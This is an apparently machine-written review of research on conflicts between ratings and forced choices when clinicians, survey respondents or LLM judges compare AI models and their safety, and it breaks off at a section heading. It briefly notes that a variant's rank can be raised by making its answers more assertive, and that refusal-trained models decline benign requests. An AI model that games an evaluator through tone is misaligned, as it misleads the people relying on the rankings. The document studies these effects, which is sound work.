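The most direct evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. The safety contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which the clinician gave the chosen answer a lower score than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the chosen answer's score was the same or lower. If a clinician gives two answers +1 and +2 for harmlessness and picks the first, that choice counts towards both rates. If both answers get +2, either choice counts towards the second rate only.

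For harmlessness, the contradiction rate was 4.0% and the non-informativeness rate was 46.0%. For accuracy, they were 2.1% and 39.0%. Subtracting the contradiction rate from the non-informativeness rate gives the share of ties.

| | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparisons** | 5,162 | 5,164 |
| **Chosen answer scored higher** | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| **Both answers scored the same** | 42.0% | 36.9% |
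| **Chosen answer scored lower** | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| **Contradictions where the scores differed** | 6.9% | 3.3% |

When clinicians rated one answer more harmless than the other, they chose it 93% of the time. The paper puts more emphasis on its 46.0% non-informativeness rate, which is the share of choices that went to an answer not rated more harmless. But the two answers tied on harmlessness in 42.0% of all comparisons, and ties count toward the rate whichever answer the clinician chooses. Across all the safety criteria together, 19.8% of choices went to an answer that the clinician hadn't scored higher on any of them.

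A reversal, as described so far, is a conflict between an overall rating and an overall choice. These clinicians scored particular qualities and then chose the better answer overall, so their contradictions are not quite reversals. Someone can reasonably pick a slightly less harmless answer because it is much more useful. The 4.0% therefore includes deliberate trade-offs as well as inconsistencies and slips.

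The design may also have kept contradictions low. Each clinician scored and chose between the same two answers in one comparison, so a wish to be consistent could have made the scores and the choice agree more often. In Bansal, Dang and Grover's data, where different people rated and chose, the comparable figure was 34%, against the 6.9% and 3.3% above. It's impossible to tell from the clinical study how often its clinicians would have contradicted themselves if they had scored the answers separately on another day.

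### Safety against style

Elhassan and colleagues also ask which qualities best predict the clinicians' choices. They fit a statistical model to each group of features and measure its fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − ℓ(features) / ℓ(none),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the choices the clinicians made. A value of 0 means that the features predict no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that they predict every choice with certainty. The last column below converts each value into the probability that the model typically gave to the answer the clinician chose.

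| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety:** scores for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| **Surface:** length, and scores for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| **Behaviour:** refusing, or referring the user to a professional or emergency care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| **All features** | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers correctly report that surface features outweigh safety, but the margin is small. The two safety scores alone predict the choices almost as well as the three surface features do. Each group of predictors also explains most of what the other explains. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.14, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by about 0.18.

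Calling completeness a surface feature is questionable in medicine. According to the paper, an answer can cause harm by omitting red flags, and the scoring guide lists the omission of key constraints as a reason to give −1. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may therefore be choosing the safer one. A clinician who likes an answer overall may also score it generously on everything, which would raise the pseudo-R² of both groups without showing what caused the choice.

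Length is easier to separate from safety because measuring it requires no judgment. Winning answers were longer on average, and longer answers failed more often. On harmlessness, the researchers report failure rates of 22.6% for short responses and 49.7% for long ones. However, no model in the paper's main table has a harmlessness failure rate above 18.0%, so the average across those models can't exceed that either. Unless the thirteenth model, which is missing from the table, failed extremely often, the length figures must come from a different set of scores. These figures are therefore weak evidence that clinicians favor long, unsafe answers.

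Elhassan and colleagues infer from the tiny pseudo-R² for refusals that clinicians weren't biased against cautious answers, but the models refused in only about 1% to 5% of cases, depending on how the researchers grouped the responses. A feature that rare can't explain much, however strongly people react to it. We can therefore learn little from these data about how clinicians would judge a variant that refuses often.

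### Whether the preferred models fail less

The paper's second line of evidence compares each model's failure rate with its place in a Bradley-Terry ranking, which the researchers computed from the choices. The table lists the 12 models for which they give figures, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The last column shows which models the clinicians also tested on images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

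| Model | Preference rank | Harmlessness failures | Failure rank (1 = fewest) | Accuracy failures | ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 1 | 18.0% | 12 | 18.4% | No |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2 | 7.2% | 3 | 5.1% | No |
| **DeepSeek-Chat** | 3 | 5.0% | 1 | 3.3% | No |
| **GPT-5** | 4 | 14.5% | 5 | 12.3% | No |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 5 | 14.9% | 7 | 26.3% | Yes |
| **Pixtral Large** | 6 | 15.7% | 9.5 | 30.9% | Yes |
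| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 7 | 15.6% | 8 | 37.5% | Yes |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 8 | 9.2% | 4 | 6.3% | No |
| **Qwen-VL Max** | 9 | 17.7% | 11 | 42.0% | Yes |
| **Llama 3.3 70B Meditron** | 10 | 14.8% | 6 | 0.0% | No |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 11 | 6.8% | 2 | 0.0% | No |
| **GPT-4o** | 12 | 15.7% | 9.5 | 35.4% | Yes |

Elhassan and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. This statistic runs from −1, when two rankings are exactly opposite, to 1, when they are identical. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for n models

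ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences in the table add up to 267.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 267.5) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.06.

The two rankings are almost unrelated. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the discrepancy with the published correlation of −0.64, because adding one model anywhere in both rankings would leave the correlation between about −0.16 and 0.27. The direction of the published figure is also unclear, and the table supports neither possible reading. If the researchers correlated failure rates with rank numbers, −0.64 would mean that preferred models failed more often. If they used the Bradley-Terry scores, where higher is better, it would mean that preferred models failed less often, which would undermine their conclusion.

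If the correlation were near zero, the preference ranking would still be a poor guide to harmlessness, but 12 models are too few to show that it is near zero. The data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result also depends heavily on GPT-OSS, which ranks first for preference and last for harmlessness. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.38, which means preferred models tend to fail less.

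The paper's headline contrast is between GPT-OSS, the model clinicians preferred most, and "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini. But Gemini ranks second for preference, with a Bradley-Terry score of 0.73 against 0.82 for GPT-OSS, and the margins of error overlap. If these scores are logarithms of strength, as the negative values for other models suggest, clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini in about 52% of comparisons. The choices therefore provide little evidence that clinicians preferred the less safe model, though they do show that two models can be almost equally preferred and still differ greatly in how often they fail on harmlessness.

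The text also says that some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. The table has no negative average for harmlessness and only one for accuracy, −0.09 for Qwen-VL Max, which ranks ninth.

Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the test cases make all of these comparisons uncertain. Every model that clinicians tested on ECG images failed on accuracy more often than any model tested without them. Other models may have had very few scores. The error range for Llama 3.3's average accuracy score is 1.01 to 2.32, which extends past the scale's maximum of 2.

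The models were judged on different cases, which may also explain why individual choices follow the safety scores so closely while the model rankings do not. Clinicians compare two answers to the same question, so a model can win often on difficult cases while giving many harmful answers. A model that loses often on easy cases, where both answers are safe, will have a lower failure rate, though it might have done worse on the difficult cases.

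An answer can win a comparison and still be unacceptable. Clinicians scored 89.9% of the 1,226 responses about ECGs as failures on harmlessness or accuracy, but none of the 41 responses about general surgery. A clinician who compares two dangerous ECG readings still has to pick one, and the winner gains as much in the Bradley-Terry ranking as the better of two safe answers would.

### Two ways of training a model for safety

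OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison of variants. It compares safe-completion training with the older method of training a model either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Under the older method, the wording of a request could matter more than its content. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

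Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and for helpfulness, h, and rewards the model with the product,

r = h × s.

A fully dangerous answer gets no credit, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little credit, while a safe answer that offers general information or an alternative can get more.

The researchers tested two pairs of models. The models in the first pair shared the same architecture and pretraining and were meant to differ only in safety training, so they fit the definition of model variants used here. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in other ways, including overall capability.

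For the human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, some harmless, some malicious and some ambiguous. Three to five reviewers saw each prompt with the two models' answers side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They first scored the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), using their own judgement rather than OpenAI's policy. They then ranked the answers for helpfulness and for balance, meaning which one better combined helpfulness with avoiding harm. They could rank answers as tied, though the instructions discouraged ties in the balance ranking.

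| | Refusal-trained variant | Safe-completion variant | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average safety score, 0 to 3** | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| **Answers scored 2 or 3** | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| **Wins on helpfulness** | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The scores and rankings agreed overall. In both pairs, the model trained with safe completions had the higher average safety score and won more often on both helpfulness and balance. Reviewers also considered fewer of its answers clearly unsafe, 33% fewer in the controlled pair and 50% fewer in the other.

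This agreement provides little evidence about reversals, because in each pair the same model was, on average, both safer and more helpful, so it would win at any weight on safety. Reviewers also rated only safety and ranked only helpfulness and balance, so the study has no overall rating to compare with the balance rankings. It also does not report how often an individual reviewer's scores and rankings conflicted.

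A trade-off may still exist within part of the data. On a larger set of prompts, an automated grader rated the safe-completion variant of the controlled pair slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On malicious requests in general, it rated that variant's safe answers over 1 point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. If human reviewers saw the same pattern, they would score the refusal-trained variant as safer on those prompts but rank the other as more helpful. Their choices of the better balance would then show which advantage mattered more to them. The published human results combine all types of prompt, so they don't show whether reviewers saw this pattern or which advantage they preferred.

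OpenAI could test for contradictions without collecting new data by counting how often each reviewer chose an answer as better balanced after giving it a lower safety score than its rival, as Elhassan and colleagues did with clinicians. A high rate on malicious prompts would show that reviewers knowingly gave up some safety for helpfulness. However, the procedure might affect the result, because reviewers had to explain their rankings in writing, which could strengthen the prominence effect if Slovic's account of it is right. The question about balance also reminded them to consider harm.

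### Calling a quality important and giving it up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people can call interpretability important and still favour an AI system that lacks it. Interpretability meant that people could understand how the AI reached its decisions. The study surveyed 2,475 people about AI in areas such as medical treatment, hiring and parole. It predates the public release of ChatGPT and concerns AI systems that make decisions, not chatbots.

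On a scale from 1 to 5, a representative American sample rated the importance of interpretability at 3.70 on average, and a representative British sample rated it at 3.68. In another experiment, 261 Americans rated the importance of interpretability separately for AI models that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The average rating fell slightly as accuracy rose, but it was at least 3.72 at every level.

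Other participants then had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average, the 112 people in the first version and the 1,344 in the second favoured accuracy.

When a decision had serious consequences, people rated interpretability as more important but also moved the slider further towards accuracy. The same happened when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. These shifts were extremely small when each person saw only the high-stakes or the low-stakes version of a decision, and clearer when each person saw both. Nussberger and colleagues suggest that seeing the versions together made the differences more noticeable, which fits the evidence on separate and joint presentation.

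These results don't show a reversal, because participants rated the importance of interpretability but not of accuracy. They could consistently regard both as important and accuracy as more important. The slider also didn't force a choice, because participants could leave it in the middle. The average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, although the paper describes participants as sacrificing interpretability. The researchers add that defining accuracy in terms of avoiding mistakes may have made it more attractive.

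The study shows why a developer can't use importance ratings to predict which variant an evaluator will choose. Rating safety's importance 5 out of 5 doesn't show how much coding ability the evaluator would give up for it. For the fictional A and B, it is more useful to ask whether 4 more points of refusals are worth 8 fewer points on the coding test, because someone could call safety extremely important and still answer no.

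### Choices between whole systems

A limited literature search found no study that asked people both to rate and to choose between whole model variants with stated capability and safety figures, though one may exist. Several similar studies lack at least one of these elements.

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose an AI system for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, system B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and system C was 95% accurate and not transparent. About a third of participants chose each one. People were more likely to favour accuracy in medicine than in the other areas. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports a similar pattern from two earlier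 British citizens' juries of 18 members each, in which jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy elsewhere.

Hunsicker and colleagues also showed half of the participants accuracy rates and the other half error rates, so system C was described as either right 95% of the time or wrong 5% of the time. The wording did not significantly affect which system people chose. But when people then rated the system they had chosen, those who had seen accuracy rates rated it 0.17 points higher for competence on a five-point scale and 0.18 points higher for trust.

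One possible explanation is that people could easily compare the three figures when choosing, whatever the wording, but had no similar comparison to guide their ratings of competence and trust. The result is only suggestive, because the margin of error on the choices is wide enough to include a moderate effect. Participants also rated only the system they had chosen, so nobody could rate one system higher after choosing another.

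The experiment also tested whether people choose differently when they must justify their decision, as Slovic's explanation of the prominence effect would predict. At first sight, participants who expected to justify their choice leaned more towards accuracy. However, the researchers declined to interpret this result because it depended on whether they excluded people who had failed an attention check.

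Other experiments collect only choices. Participants in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) chose between hypothetical AI plans that differed in price and in how the company handled their data. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the same general method to study which ethical principles people value in AI systems. These experiments can estimate how much weight people give each attribute when choosing, but they can't show whether ratings would produce the same weights.

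The study that best matches the required format concerns laws instead of models. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, and the proposals also varied in who would enforce the rules and at what level. Those that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often and also received higher average ratings.

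The ratings and the forced choices therefore agreed in the aggregate on a question that sets safety against something like capability. Some people could still have chosen the proposal they had rated lower, with these reversals cancelling out, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not report how often this happened. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people who chose safety were mostly picking between two kinds of regulation they could support.

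## What happens when language models are the judges

Developers who want to compare variants on thousands of prompts rarely have enough people to read all the answers, so they often use a language model as the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a cheap model can make 19,500 comparisons in under an hour for less than $7, while human experts would need about 100 days and cost about $82,000. Developers also use these judges to reward good answers during training and to pick the best of several answers to show a user. A conflict between a judge's scores and its choices can therefore affect what a variant learns as well as where it ranks.

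### How a model gives a score or a choice

To get a rating, the developer sends the judge a user's request, one answer and an instruction such as "Score from 1 to 7 how well the answer follows the request." To get a choice, the developer includes two answers and asks the judge to reply A or B, or sometimes C for a tie. Each prompt can start a new conversation, so a judge rating one answer has not seen the others.

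A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before writing a score, it might give "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 30%, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Researchers can repeat the prompt to see how much the scores vary or, if the provider allows it, read the probabilities directly.

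The order of the answers also affects which one a model chooses. When Feng and colleagues swapped the two answers in a sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts 76.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25.3% of the time.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour features irrelevant to the question they must answer. The test used 400 requests, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The prompt told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict on an original and its rewrite was a tie.

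A second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions with answers from six models. The researchers recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the rewritten answer won. The table combines the two experiments.

| Judge | Flips when scoring | Flips when choosing | Ties when scoring equal answers | Ties when comparing equal answers |
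|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters** | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| **Llama 3.3, 70 billion** | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| **Qwen 2.5, 3 billion** | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| **Qwen 2.5, 72 billion** | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges chose between answers and 9% when they scored them. The three styles had nearly the same effect, and the larger judges did no better than the smaller ones. The judges rarely declared a tie between equally good answers, even though the prompt allowed it. Most of the disagreement on those pairs must therefore be tie mismatches.

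A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score would also be unaffected by flattery, so the researchers checked whether scoring could still detect bad answers. They paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three. Without a change of style, both scores and choices usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the worse answer sounded more assertive and broke only one or two rules, choices became much less accurate, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers tested only assertiveness and the two larger judges here, but this is the best evidence that choosing led to mistakes and not just to fewer ties.

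The flip rates are harder to interpret because nobody had verified the quality of the MT-Bench answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrote the answers, was newer and generally more capable than the models that wrote the originals, and may have made some answers clearer as well as more assertive. The experiment did not include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many verdicts flip after any change of wording.

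Tripathi and colleagues also used the verdicts to rank the six models, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking based on choices and less in the one based on scores. The ranking based on scores was not necessarily better, because it had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a small model that most other comparisons put far behind GPT-4. The experiment concerns instruction-following and general quality, not safety, but it shows that a developer could improve a variant's rank by changing its tone.

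### Analysing each answer before comparing them

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argued that comparing answers side by side amplifies a judge's biases. They used 1,131 human verdicts on MT-Bench answers and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a test in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. On the adversarial pairs, language-model judges chose the wrong answer more often when they compared the two answers than when they scored each one separately, but comparing worked better on ordinary pairs.

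The researchers also read the explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse answer but still picked it. Jeong and colleagues therefore proposed PREPAIR, in which the judge first analyses each answer in a separate prompt, then receives both answers and both analyses and chooses between the answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

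| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: choices | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: choices | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| **GPT-4** | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| **GPT-4o** | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

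The benefit seems to come from analysing the answers separately, not just from writing more. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 78.1% when it analysed each answer in a separate prompt. When it saw both answers together and analysed them in turn, its accuracy was 68.7%, about the same as with no analysis. The method needs an extra call to the judge for each answer, but a developer can store each analysis and reuse it in other comparisons involving that answer.

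PREPAIR had little to correct in the strongest judge. On adversarial pairs, scores beat choices by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o. This suggests that better judges may resist superficial features even when they compare responses, but Tripathi and colleagues found no such improvement between small and large judges. The two experiments used different models and different tricks, so newer judges need to be tested separately. The advantage of choices on ordinary pairs is also uncertain, because judges scored those pairs in whole numbers and some of their apparent errors may have been ties.

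### Small score gaps and unstable winners

A judge may also pick a winner between two responses that it scores almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks, each with one response by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. For each task, each judge compared the two responses 50 times and scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10. Both judges are small models that were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026.

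The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yet on many tasks the judges nearly always chose the same response. Yagubyan calls the share of verdicts that differ from a judge's most common one the flip rate. It averaged 13.6%, but exceeded 20% on 28% of tasks.

The flip rate is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree, which would be 23.5% for a task with an average flip rate and no ties. The paper's statement that one in seven verdicts would change in a second run therefore understates the noise for such a task.

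Yagubyan concludes that choices can create winners where there is no meaningful difference in quality, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The statistical test compared the two sets of responses across all 29 tasks and showed no significant difference in scores. But if GPT-4o wrote the better response on some tasks and GPT-4o-mini on others, the differences would cancel out. Given the variation in scores that the paper reports, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points between two responses scored 50 times each. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, so at least some of the choices probably reflected small but real differences in the judge's own assessments.

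A developer who asks for only one score per response would miss these differences, because a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Forced choices may be more sensitive than ratings. Whether a gap of 0.2 points out of 10 should decide a release is a separate question.

The choices and scores also favoured different responses. Response A was GPT-4o-mini's most frequent choice in 21 of the 29 tasks, although the average score across both judges was slightly lower for A (9.3) than for B (9.4). Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for the first response shown, but also describes the order as random. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own responses, since it generated every response A. The paper does not report how often a judge's most frequent choice on a task had the lower average score, which is needed to count reversals.

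Repeating the question and taking a majority vote makes choices steadier. On average, 11 votes were enough to match the result of all 50 votes 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 15 votes matched it only 90% of the time. Removing most of the randomness from the judge's output reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases, so even a consistent verdict can depend on the wording.

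### Using all the probabilities

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, try to reduce disagreement between a judge's scores and its choices by changing how the judge gives a score. They measure this disagreement as "score-comparison inconsistency", which counts reversals and tie mismatches together and so equals 100% minus the consistency rate.

TrustJudge attributes the disagreement to information lost in whole-number scores. A judge normally reports one score, even if it gave several scores a substantial probability. TrustJudge multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. In this fictional example, a judge scores three answers from 1 to 5.

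| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most probable score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer X** | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.20 |
| **Answer Y** | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.70 |
| **Answer Z** | 40% | 25% | 35% | 3 | 3.95 |

For X, the average is 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.20. X and Y tie on the judge's most probable score, but X is clearly ahead on the average. Z scores lower than Y on the most probable score but higher on the average. If the judge then chose Z over Y, the choice would count as a reversal when ratings use the most probable score and as agreement when they use the average.

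TrustJudge also has the judge score answers out of 100 and converts the average back to the original scale. Wang and colleagues tested both changes on pairs of answers to general questions, not ones chosen to test safety. The table shows how often scores and choices were inconsistent.

| Judge | Ordinary score out of 5 | Average of probabilities only | Score out of 100 only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
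| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters** | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| **Llama 3.1, 70 billion** | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| **GPT-4o** | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Inconsistency also fell from 36.7% to 29.2% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All the starting figures are much lower than the 58% for GPT-3.5 in Bansal, Dang and Grover's study, probably because Wang and colleagues chose answers from every part of the scale, so many pairs differed obviously in quality.

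The published figures count both reversals and pairs with equal scores but a winner in the comparison, so these improvements don't show that reversals became rarer. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs have equal scores but a winner. Breaking each tie at random would make about 10 of them agree with the choice and turn the other 10 into reversals. Inconsistency would fall by about 10 points, although the new scores contained no new information. This effect could account for some of the fall of 5 to 8 points in the table.

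More consistent scores were also not always more accurate. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-checked reference in 50.3% of cases for GPT-4o, 51.8% for the larger Llama model, and 45.4% for the smallest judge. On the 100-point scale, it was closer in 52% to 56% of cases.

TrustJudge applies the same idea to choices. Suppose a judge gives X a probability of 0.50 and Y 0.40 with the answers in one order, then X 0.30 and Y 0.60 with the order reversed. The usual method records a tie because the verdicts conflict. TrustJudge adds the probabilities, which gives X 0.80 and Y 1.00, and picks Y. For GPT-4o, this reduced the share of four-answer sets with contradictory choices, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, from 11.7% to 2.8%. The choices are more consistent, but this doesn't show that they follow the right criterion.

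### Choosing safer gambles, pricing riskier ones higher

In 2026, a preregistered experiment repeated Lichtenstein and Slovic's comparison of choices and prices with four newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models saw 28 pairs of gambles, in which one gamble offered a modest prize and the other a larger but less likely one. In separate conversations, each model chose between the gambles and named a selling price for each. The experiment repeated every question ten times, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

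| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher** | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| **Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher** | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| **Total inconsistency** | 48.4% | 30.7% |

At both settings, about four-fifths of the inconsistency ran in the same direction as in people. Inconsistency was low when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models weren't just bad at comparing gambles. Inconsistency fell in all four models at the highest setting, but mostly because their answers became less random. The lower limit on disagreement, calculated from the totals alone, fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%. The disagreement above that limit, which comes from randomness in the answers, fell from 14.2 percentage points to 3.6.

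More reasoning therefore left most of the systematic difference in place, and it does not always help. Wang and colleagues found that a small Llama model trained to reason had a score-comparison inconsistency of 58.8%, about twice that of a Llama model of the same size without that training. They suspect that training on mathematics made the reasoning model a worse judge.

The gambling experiment is preliminary, and the models in it gave prices rather than scores. "Safer" in this experiment means only a better chance of winning some money. The result shows that recent models can give systematically different answers when asked about value in two ways, but it does not predict which of two AI variants they would favour.

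### Results that concern safety

The most relevant figures on safety come from Feng and colleagues, who had 13 judges score and compare answers to 650 questions, some of them about safety. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closer to comparing two similar variants. The table shows, for five of the judges, how often the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

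| Judge | Easy set, all questions | Easy set, safety | Hard set, all questions | Hard set, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-Chat** | 77.7% | 65.4% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 70.2% | 67.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 68.5% | 34.4% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 65.2% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 23.6% |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 46.2% | 47.7% | 38.4% | 52.6% |

Safety had the lowest consistency of the five question categories for 12 of the 13 judges in the easy set, but for only two in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency on easy safety questions was about half its overall rate, yet its choices contradicted each other on only 10.0% of those pairs when the order of the answers changed. Its choices were fairly steady, so noise in them can't explain the lower consistency.

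Ties are a more likely cause. Two procedures that always named a winner would agree about half the time by chance, so agreement of only 34.4% suggests that many pairs had equal scores or tied in the comparison. For example, if several models safely declined a harmful request, the judge might give them all full marks and still prefer one refusal to another. This is a guess, because the published rates do not separate ties from reversals. The judges also chose answers to safety questions by which was better, not specifically by which was safer.

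Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced contradictions between the two answer orders by 16.1%. They didn't test whether fixed criteria also bring choices closer to scores.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied safety-related values, but compared two kinds of choice. They asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, then had the models choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk. They ranked 16 values from each set of choices and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

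When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two sets of rankings varied widely. Allowing "equal" and "it depends" in the abstract questions improved the match, and the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The rankings excluded these neutral answers, so only the clearer preferences remained. But when neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models declined to pick a side in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to produce a reliable ranking.

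A low correlation here is not evidence of a reversal, because a model that answers "it depends" both times hasn't contradicted itself. The experiment does show that a forced choice can hide how often a model has no firm preference. A judge that must choose between variants A and B could produce a clear winner even if it would usually have said that the answer depends on who will use the model. Telling the models to follow their own stated ranking did not reliably make their choices match it, and often made the match worse.

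### Are these the human effects?

The gambling result looks most like a human one, although the less common pattern appeared more often in the models than among Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. A question about price may draw attention to amounts of money in both people and models. The models may also have learned the pattern from human writing, including descriptions of the original experiments, so similar answers don't show that the same process produced them.

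The bias towards assertive answers is harder to explain by the prominence effect, in which choice favours the attribute that people consider more important. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges that only formatting mattered, so the effect would have made choices follow that instruction more closely than scores did. Instead, choices gave more weight than scores did to assertiveness, which should not have counted at all.

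Evaluability offers a better comparison. A judge that sees only one answer may have no standard for how assertive it should sound, while a second answer makes the difference obvious. PREPAIR provides some support, because accuracy improved when the judge analysed the answers separately, even though it still had to choose at the end. However, the judges in these style experiments never scored answers with both in view, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of seeing two answers from that of having to pick one.

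If the bias carries over to safety, it could push choices in the opposite direction from the prominence effect. A refusal is often short and cautious, while a full answer is longer and more confident. A human committee that considers safety most important might favour B more often when choosing than when rating, whereas a language model might favour A more often when choosing because A refuses less and so sounds more assertive. A developer could test this by rewriting both variants' outputs in the same tone and at a similar length, without changing what they disclose or refuse, and asking the model for new scores and choices. If the choices moved towards B and the scores stayed the same, style had caused at least part of the disagreement.

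## Deciding whether the rating or the choice should count

If an evaluator rates A higher and chooses B, more ratings and choices will show how reliably this reversal happens, but not which answer is right. No experiment seems to have checked either procedure against a known right answer for whole model variants, so the arguments for each rest on evidence about job candidates, consumer goods and people's judgements of single requests to AI.

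### The case for the choice

The argument for acting on the choice has four steps:

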